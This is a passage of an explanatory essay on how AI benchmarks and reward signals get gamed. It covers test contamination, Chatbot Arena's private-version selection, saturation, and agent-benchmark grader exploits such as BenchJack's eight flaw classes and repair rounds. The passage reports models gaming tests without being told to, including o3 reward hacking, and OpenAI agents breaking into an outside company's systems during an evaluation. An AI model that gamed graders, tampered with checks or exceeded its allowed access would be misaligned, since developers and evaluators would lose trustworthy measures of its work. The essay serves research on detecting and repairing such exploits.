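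In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one with more than 35,000. In most competitions the two scores nearly matched, and submissions with higher public scores also had higher private scores. The gaps were sometimes larger among the top tenth of submissions, but typically stayed below one percentage point.

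Of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One had only 90 public examples, two had 100 and 209 private ones, one used brain recordings from seven people, and in the fifth the split was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 examples. That fits the invented case above, where luck added 13 points on a small test set and less than 1.5 on a large one.

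The analysis did find traces of overfitting. Many competitions had more large gaps than expected by chance, especially among the best submissions. But in a test set with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

Kaggle is a better test of accidental overfitting than of gaming. A contestant who inflated the public score gained nothing, because the private score decided who won. ImageNet researchers had more temptation to inflate their scores, since most tuned their models on the same photographs used to compute their published scores.

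Later work mostly agrees. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews both studies and concludes that overfitting was, surprisingly, not the main problem. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines a related risk, that people tuning a model's settings will pick ones that only look good on the tuning data. About 60% of tuning runs showed no such effect. In the rest, repeatedly splitting the data in different ways reduced the effect considerably compared with a single split.

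### Inflated scores and wrong rankings

Reusing a test can inflate scores without changing which model ranks higher. Suppose model A would get 80% of new questions right and model B 78%. If reuse adds five points to both, they score 85% and 83%. Someone choosing between them still picks A, but expects it to make 15 errors per 100 new questions when it will make about 20. If reuse adds five points only to B, B scores 83% against A's 80%, and that person picks the worse model.

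ImageNet's ranking of models held up through almost ten years of competition, but the absolute scores depended heavily on which photographs were in the test. The benchmark's validity was high when measured as a correlation. Roelofs and colleagues studied the size of the gaps in scores, not changes in rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores can swap many places by chance.

### Memorised arithmetic

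Language models bring a different risk, which researchers call contamination. Developers train them on text from the web, which includes many of the tests, so the training data may contain the questions and answers. Contamination requires no repeated tuning, and it can affect one developer's models much more than another's.

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. To check for contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They took more care than most to show that the new problems were no harder:

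- People who tried to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.
- Two language models whose training data came from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets.

The worst models scored about eight points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. The drop was uneven enough to change rankings, unlike the one on ImageNet, because a model whose score is inflated by eight points can outscore a rival that is seven points better. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their developers were mainly gaming the old test.

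Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8k problems, and the more readily a model did so, the larger its gap tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But the models with inflated scores had also learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

The leading models may have done well on GSM1k because their developers removed test questions from the training data, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score showed no sign of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have removed test questions from the training data for that model alone.

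GSM8k was about three years old at the time, much younger than ImageNet had been in 2019, and its rankings were less reliable. This fits the claim that long-contested metrics are harder to game, but age is probably not the cause. The difference is that the training data could contain GSM8k's answers, and the longer a text-based test stays on the web, the more chances it has to end up in training data.

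### Choosing the best of 27 versions

On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard created in 2023, visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because visitors write the questions, there is no fixed set to memorise. The operators turn the votes into scores that, like chess ratings, account for each opponent's strength. AI companies and journalists soon treated the leaderboard as a standard way to compare chatbots.

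Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model in the Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 in one month, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

A company that picks its highest-scoring version may be picking the one voters prefer or the one with the luckiest votes. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

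Arena, the operator, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose among many scores can benefit from noise by picking the highest. The margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

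The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues ran simulations, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. If the points work as they do in chess, a gain of 11 points would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52%, and a gain of 100 points would raise it to 64%.

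New votes can correct for luck, but not for a model that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. Singh and colleagues tested for this by training a model on different amounts of Arena data. Without any, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. When 70% of the training mixture came from Arena, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

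The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Arena said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for. It promised to state this more clearly and to mark the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response ignored the main issue, that choosing among hidden scores encourages companies to game the leaderboard.

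Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They noticed the problem after entering a model in 2024, when they thought it was appearing in too few contests and asked the operators why. Companies that lost money to LIBOR manipulation had no comparable way to investigate. Chatbot Arena was only two years old when the Cohere researchers and others from several universities exposed the private testing and got a partial fix, so a metric doesn't need a long history for capable people to challenge it.

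### When the best models become indistinguishable

A benchmark can also become less useful without any gaming. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest level anyone has reached. Their index compares the first and fifth models:

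S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how much that difference could vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the scores are too close to separate and close to 0 when they are far apart. The usual standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues wanted to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, so they replaced n with its square root:

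SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. With 400 questions, √n is 20, the standard error (SE) is about 0.090, and the gap divided by the SE (R) is 0.22. The saturation score (S) is then about 0.95, which counts as very high. With the same scores on 40,000 questions, √n is 200, SE is about 0.029 and R is 0.70, so S is about 0.61, which counts as moderate.

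The adjustment makes a big difference. With the usual standard error, S would be about 0.38 for 400 questions and practically zero for 40,000, where a two-point gap is almost ten standard errors wide. When Akhtar and colleagues also tried the usual standard error, the benchmarks ranked in much the same order, but only 18% stayed at the same saturation level on the study's five-level scale. Their headline count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7 therefore depends on a choice that other researchers might make differently.

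Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It was high or very high in 42.9% of those released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many features, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built in, because having more questions lowers the saturation score, S, by definition.

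Age could have a stronger effect than these figures indicate. Akhtar and colleagues took many of their benchmarks from developers' reports published since 2022, choosing only those that appeared in at least five reports. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that no longer separates their models, so some of the most saturated old benchmarks may be missing from the sample.

The study also found no sign that keeping a test set private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Each one shifts the saturation rate for private benchmarks by 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. Privacy may also be the wrong remedy for saturation. It stops models from memorising the answers, as with GSM1k, but a private arithmetic test will still saturate if every leading model learns to do arithmetic. Benchmarks written by experts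 did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

### Real progress can saturate a test

Saturation shows that scores are close together but not how the models achieved them. Five models that master a subject may all score 99%, which saturates the test without any gaming. But if one developer trains a model on the answers and its rivals do not, that model may lead by 20 points. The saturation index would then be low, and the benchmark would look healthy even though its ranking was wrong. Developers can also inflate scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring software, and saturation doesn't show whether they did.

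Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* as a test that would not saturate quickly. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, with a prize fund of $500,000, and the published version has 2,500 questions. The organisers tried each question on several leading models before human review, and normally rejected those the models could answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% in early 2025, but the organisers already thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of the year.

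By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for that model with tools such as web search. The two figures were measured under different conditions, but tools explain only a small part of the rise. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

The way the organisers chose the questions also exaggerates the rise a little. They kept questions that a particular group of models had failed, so a new model with the same ability but different weaknesses would probably have done slightly better. This might explain the first few points of the rise, but hardly all 66.

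Gaming is harder to rule out because the questions have been public since early 2025. In the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up there. These measures address cheating during the test, but not questions the model read in training. To help detect memorisation, Phan and colleagues kept a second set of questions private. If a model does equally well on both sets, memorisation is unlikely to explain its score.

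The exam was not saturated either. Akhtar and colleagues gave it a saturation index of 0.22, with 11.4 points between the first and fifth models. In Anthropic's November table, four models scored between 57.2% and 74.2%. Putting the highest and lowest of these scores into the formula gives an index of about 0.04. If all the leading models eventually score around 95%, the index will be close to 1, whether they have learned the subjects or memorised the answers.

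## AI agent benchmarks: attack and repair over several rounds

There are more ways to game an agent benchmark than a list of questions, where the main way is to get hold of the answers. The model acts as an agent by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites, and a program called the grader then checks whether it has completed the task. If the agent can alter something the grader relies on, it may pass without doing the work.

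SWE-bench is a widely cited coding benchmark whose tasks come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent submits a change to a project's code. The grader restores the official test files, but leaves other files the agent has added, and then runs the project's tests. An added file of nine lines can make every test report a pass even though the bug is still there.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed known cases of this kind and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes:

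- The agent and the grader share a computer, so the agent can change what the grader will read.
- The agent can reach the correct answers, on the same disk or on a public website.
- The grader runs text from the agent as program code.
- An AI model does the grading and may follow instructions that the agent puts in its answer.
- The grader looks for the right word anywhere in the answer, so a long list of guesses can pass.
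- The scoring rules have gaps, such as awarding a pass when no test has run.
- The grader accepts results that the agent could have written itself.
- The agent has permissions it does not need, which makes the other flaws easier to exploit.

### Ten benchmarks under attack

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built these classes into BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's software, look for flaws and write a working attack. The attack had to go through the benchmark's official procedure, could not change the benchmark's code beforehand, and could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

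In May 2026, researchers reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, the attack passed at least about 90% of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, it worked on only one type of task. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score.

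A second coding agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack attacked the patched version. The patches stopped almost all of the original attacks. But on six of the ten benchmarks, new attacks succeeded on more than half as many tasks as the original attacks had. Wang and colleagues continued for three rounds on the four benchmarks where the first patches had worked best. The table gives the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by cheating. Most of the dates are when the paper introducing the benchmark appeared, though Terminal-Bench was in use some months before its paper.

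| Benchmark | Published | Before repair | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| AgentBench | August 2023 | 33% | 15% | Under 10% |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 100% | 80% | Not tried |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | 99% | 99% | Not tried |
| NetArena | June 2025 | 99% | 69% | Not tried |
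| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 100% | 23% | Under 10% |
| Terminal-Bench | January 2026 | 100% | 95% | Not tried |
| SkillsBench | February 2026 | 90% | 90% | Not tried |
| FrontierSWE | 2026 | 100% | 100% | Not tried |

Years of use had not made the older benchmarks harder to game. WebArena was almost three years old and OSWorld two, and BenchJack could pass every task on both. But the older benchmarks were easier to repair. The rank correlation between a benchmark's publication date and the share of its tasks BenchJack could still pass after one round of repair is about 0.8, which is high even for a sample of ten.

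Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to each benchmark's original design. Patches held best where the grader read data produced outside the agent's control. OSWorld, for example, runs its grader on a different machine from the agent's. On Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, the agent has full control of the environment in which the tests later run, so it can work around almost any patch there. One SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next attack used bigger files. SWE-bench Pro is a year newer than SWE-bench Verified but did much better after repair, because its patches moved part of the grading out of the agent's environment. The age pattern may therefore result more from the recent popularity of long coding tasks in which the agent and the tests share an environment than from any benefit of age.

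There are reasons to be cautious about the two zeros. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both attacked and patched the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same weakness in both roles. Another attacker might still find an exploit. No third agent checked that honest solutions still passed, and a grader that rejects every solution would also produce a zero. One OSWorld patch automatically failed any task whose expected answer came from the machine the agent controlled, so honest agents would fail those tasks too.

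### Why competition had not exposed the flaws

Developers had been competing on several of these benchmarks for years, but competitors have little reason to report a flaw that raises their scores. A developer whose model solves the tasks as intended may never notice the flaw. One that does notice has to be careful about using it, because a perfect score with no working solutions would attract attention. An auditor tries to get such a score and publishes the method.

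The cheating found on SWE-bench was more modest. The makers of a model called IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4%, but Wang and colleagues report that roughly a quarter of its correct answers came from copying the official fixes out of the project's history. Rivals have a motive to expose such cheating, but they can't detect it from a score alone and need to see what the agent did. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual response as reactive, with organisers removing the submission and patching that one grader after somebody discovers an exploit.

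Developers have a much better reason to complain about flaws that lower their scores than about flaws that raise them. The history of SWE-bench fits this pattern. OpenAI found that some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, so models scored lower than they should have. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. This was a serious repair, but it dealt with errors that hurt models that weren't cheating, and BenchJack later passed all 500 problems by cheating.

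OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for reasons unrelated to attacks on the grader. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the task never mentioned.

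That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that describe the change the tests checked for. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The research group Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

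OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argued that this benchmark also contained broken tasks, and three months later BenchJack passed all 731 tasks in it. A new benchmark has had less time to leak into training data, but that doesn't make its grader more secure.

### What more rounds of repair achieve

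Zhong and colleagues added a third agent, a solver, to the attacker and the fixer, and accepted a patch only if the solver could still complete the task honestly. All three agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then attacked the patched tasks. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, its attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%. With hints about exploits that people had discovered, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The defences built against one AI attacker were thus less effective against human ideas, which is a reason to doubt that BenchJack's zeros would hold against a different attacker.

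The patches also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed, from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster programs for graphics chips, the same team saved money by checking patches against one reference solution instead of using a solver. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. After the team relaxed two of the defences, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

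In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran the process for up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They first moved each grader into a separate environment that received only the agent's output. A smaller OpenAI model then attacked and repaired the graders, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5 tested them at several stages. The table gives the share of Opus 5's cheating attempts that succeeded.

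| Stage | Attacker sees only the task | Attacker can read the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 99% |
| Separate grader | 30% | 96% |
| 2 rounds | 18% | 77% |
| 5 rounds | 13% | 73% |
| 10 rounds | 13% | 67% |
| 15 rounds | 12% | 63% |

Honest attempts passed almost as often at the end (91%) as at the start (93%). The separation and the first two rounds produced nearly all the improvement against an attacker who saw only the task, and the last ten rounds added one percentage point. The later rounds kept helping against an attacker who could read the grader, but most of those attacks still succeeded after all 15 rounds.

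This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of contestation than the history of any single benchmark does. The tasks and models stayed the same while the number of rounds increased, and the graders became harder to game without years of use. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on the separated grader and making one repair at the end. With similar checks on honest solutions, attackers who could read the grader succeeded 83% of the time after the single repair, compared with 63% after the repeated rounds. In one task, each patch led the attacker to a new trick that it had no reason to try against the original grader. Part of the advantage of repeated rounds may simply come from making more repairs.

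The finished graders were also weaker when the smaller model had to attack without reading their code. They let through 91% of informed attacks, compared with 63% when it could read the code. A metric attacked many times by opponents who cannot see how the grading works would therefore be much weaker than one would expect from the number of attacks.

### Cheating without instructions

In these experiments the researchers told the agents to cheat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using BenchJack's attacks in ordinary tests, and some of those attacks may be hard for a model to invent while it works on a task. But models also cheat without being told to. Zhong and colleagues note that in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that o3 gamed 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Telling a model not to cheat did not reliably help.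 In METR results reprinted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, found cheating in all ten of o3's runs on one task, and in three of ten after a change to the instructions.

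METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. The 2025 figure was about twice as high, but the two aren't comparable because the earlier one covers all runs on a different set of tasks. The later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. METR normally estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured in human working time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures reliable.

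*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The gap may reflect differences in the models and conditions, or in how thoroughly each study searched, since the newer one audited each of its 1,518 runs individually. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

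In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation was scored. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a more recent report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds up, their scores will be more trustworthy even on benchmarks that nobody has repaired, but a model more prone to cheating could still exploit those benchmarks' flaws.

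## Reward signals in AI training: retraining the grader against its exploits

Cheating on a benchmark raises an agent's score but doesn't change the model, whereas cheating during training can do both. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, gives each one a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A trick that first appears in one answer out of a thousand can therefore become the model's usual behaviour. The developer may then repair the grader and train again, so a single experiment can contain several rounds of the cycle that took job-training officials twenty years.

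Rewards come from several kinds of grader. When quality is a matter of judgement, as with summaries, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model scores the answers because people are too slow and expensive to judge them all. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. Researchers call these verifiable rewards, although the program checks only what it was written to check. For open-ended questions in medicine or science, a developer can give each question a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have another AI model decide which criteria an answer meets.

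### How far a reward model can be trusted

Overoptimisation means training so hard on an imperfect reward that true quality stops improving or gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stood in for the human judges. The researchers used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small model and used the large one to measure "true" reward. This gave them a second measure of quality that nobody was trying to raise, which most of the earlier cases lacked.

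The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers differ more from the starting model's typical answers. Gao and colleagues measured this difference by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the best of n answers it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that

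true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast true reward rises at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β). In the table, α = 1.

| Distance d | True reward if β = 0.1 | True reward if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 (peak) | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 (peak) |
| 15 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

With these illustrative numbers, halving β moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after examining results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 by generating more answers would take about 200 billion per question.

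Larger reward models had a lower β, and more comparison data also reduced overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proposed a new formula for the same problem. The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's tests, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and used it to predict how much retraining the reward model would help. A developer could divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, true reward would be βd log k higher than with a single round. With four rounds, half of that gain would come from adding the second round, 29% from the third and 21% from the fourth. Retraining would not reduce the part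 of the shortfall caused by noise, which is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this kind of repair in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a simulated judge with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

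Retraining the reward model partly worked. After one round, the true scores of models that had moved far from their starting point fell below zero. After four rounds, this no longer happened under any method of handling the data, at least when the language model restarted from its original state each round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's also narrowed. But for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

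They compared reward models trained on the newest 1,000 judgements, on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, and most of its advantage probably came from having up to four times as much data. The sample did slightly better than the newest judgements alone, so old judgements seem to have had a little value even when the amount of data stayed the same. The newest judgements alone still prevented the collapse, which suggests that judging the latest model's answers helps even without extra data.

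The researchers also varied where the language model started each round. Restarting it from its original state was most reliable. When they continued from the latest version, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become so uniform that they left little variety for further training to use. Starting from a blend of the old and new versions gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

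Repairing a grader differs from repairing a metric used on people because the developer can also return the model to a copy saved before it learned to exploit the grader. A government that repairs a school test or a job-training target still has the same teachers and staff, with the habits they formed under the old measure.

The experiment used a language model with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, far fewer than commercial systems have. The simulated judge also could not be wrong, because its scores defined true quality. But human judges can fall for the same tricks as a reward model. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Retraining on more judgements from people fooled in this way would not have removed the error.

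### Why a stable metric can still be a bad one

Ideally, retraining would continue until there was nothing left to correct. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when retraining reaches that point for any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to refit the prediction to the new data, but the new prediction changes people's behaviour again.

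One of their formulas can describe an invented lender that sets its pass mark, θ, at the average score of its applicants. Without any gaming the average would be 1, but applicants inflate their scores by ε times the current pass mark. Each refit therefore gives a new mark of

θ′ = 1 + εθ

If the mark starts at 0 and ε is 0.5, successive refits raise it to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and it approaches 2, halving the remaining distance each time. If ε is 2, the mark rises to 1, 3, 7 and 15 and never settles. The threshold is ε = 1, where the mark rises by 1 at every refit.

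Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that refitting converges if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to changes in the rule and the error being minimised has a suitable shape. They also simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people, who could game the lender's rule by changing three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing whether they would repay. Refitting settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but did not settle when they were easy to change.

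Even when refitting settles, the result may be poor. At a pass mark of 2, the hypothetical lender has no reason to change the mark, because it matches the average score. But half of that average is inflation, which applicants spent time or money to produce and which gives the lender no information. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable rule is close to the best available one when people respond weakly and the error meets further conditions. In general, though, stable solutions "can be far from optimal" (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021, *Outside the Echo Chamber*). A metric that has needed no repair for years may have reached a stable solution of this kind.

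The theory also assumes that a rule produces the same response whenever someone introduces it, which leaves out something important about old metrics. People who collect tricks over the years, or AI models that become more capable, would respond more strongly to the same rule later. Refitting could then stop settling down, even if it once did.

### When retraining reinforces an error

In AI training, the model being graded also supplies the data used to retrain the reward model that grades it. If it has learned to write one kind of overrated answer, the next reward model will learn mostly from answers of that kind. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can then reinforce the errors the model exploits. In their simulation, ordinary training moved towards the best answer at first and later drifted away from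 it. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, in which case more data could not fully correct it.

The proposed remedy compares an answer's scores before and after the developer retrains the reward model. If the score falls, the old version probably overrated the answer, so the developer lowers the reward for similar answers. In a test on 817 questions, another AI model preferred the corrected model's answers 242 times and the ordinary model's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version with access to the true judgements did better, winning 440 to 256. The language model had only about a billion parameters, and most of the reward model stayed fixed, so this is early evidence.

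These results look less encouraging than Wolf and colleagues', perhaps because the experiments were set up differently. The reward model in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation learned from only the latest 50 examples, and the model it graded never restarted. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every judgement and restarting the model. A long history of repairs to a metric may help mainly when the people repairing it keep a record of that history.

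### Errors that the grader's own records cannot reveal

All of these repairs require someone to supply correct judgements. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied what happens without them. They asked a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grading program checked only the last two digits of the result. Each question included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model could pass by copying the hint.

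The researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the grader, and 40% failed. They then trained it against the grader for 20 rounds. On new questions, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but the share that were correct had fallen to 2.2%.

The program rewarded correct answers and copied hints equally, so nothing in the reward favoured doing the task. Moya and colleagues show that wrong answers can also become self-reinforcing, because a larger share of the accepted answers gives them more influence on the next adjustment. In their simpler simulations, the outcome therefore depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness rose with the reward when a tenth were wrong and fell throughout when half were. At 30%, it rose for a while and then fell, so an early check would have shown only the improvement.

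They also prove that a developer cannot solve this by studying the training records more closely. If the program accepts the same answers in a case where all of them are correct and in a case where some are wrong, the recorded questions, answers and rewards will be identical, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. More training only adds records of the same kind. By the same logic, people could use a grader for years without learning from its scores which answers it should have rejected.

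An outside check provides the missing information. When the researchers revealed whether each accepted answer was correct and adjusted the training to discourage the wrong ones, correctness reached 97.2%. Checking only a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. Most wrong answers in this task came from one habit, which a sample easily reveals. Rarer and more varied tricks would need more checking, and real auditors would sometimes make mistakes.

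### Starting with a better grader

A developer might avoid much of this repair by using an accurate grader from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader, both using the same rubrics. A panel of three leading AI models checked the grading but had no influence on training.

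Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
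| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong grader stayed fairly reliable during training without any repair, which is evidence against the idea that only a long history can make a metric hard to game. Its advantage was also larger than the accuracy figures from before training suggested. Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as the strong one on medical questions and nearly four times as many on science questions. During training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many overall. Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

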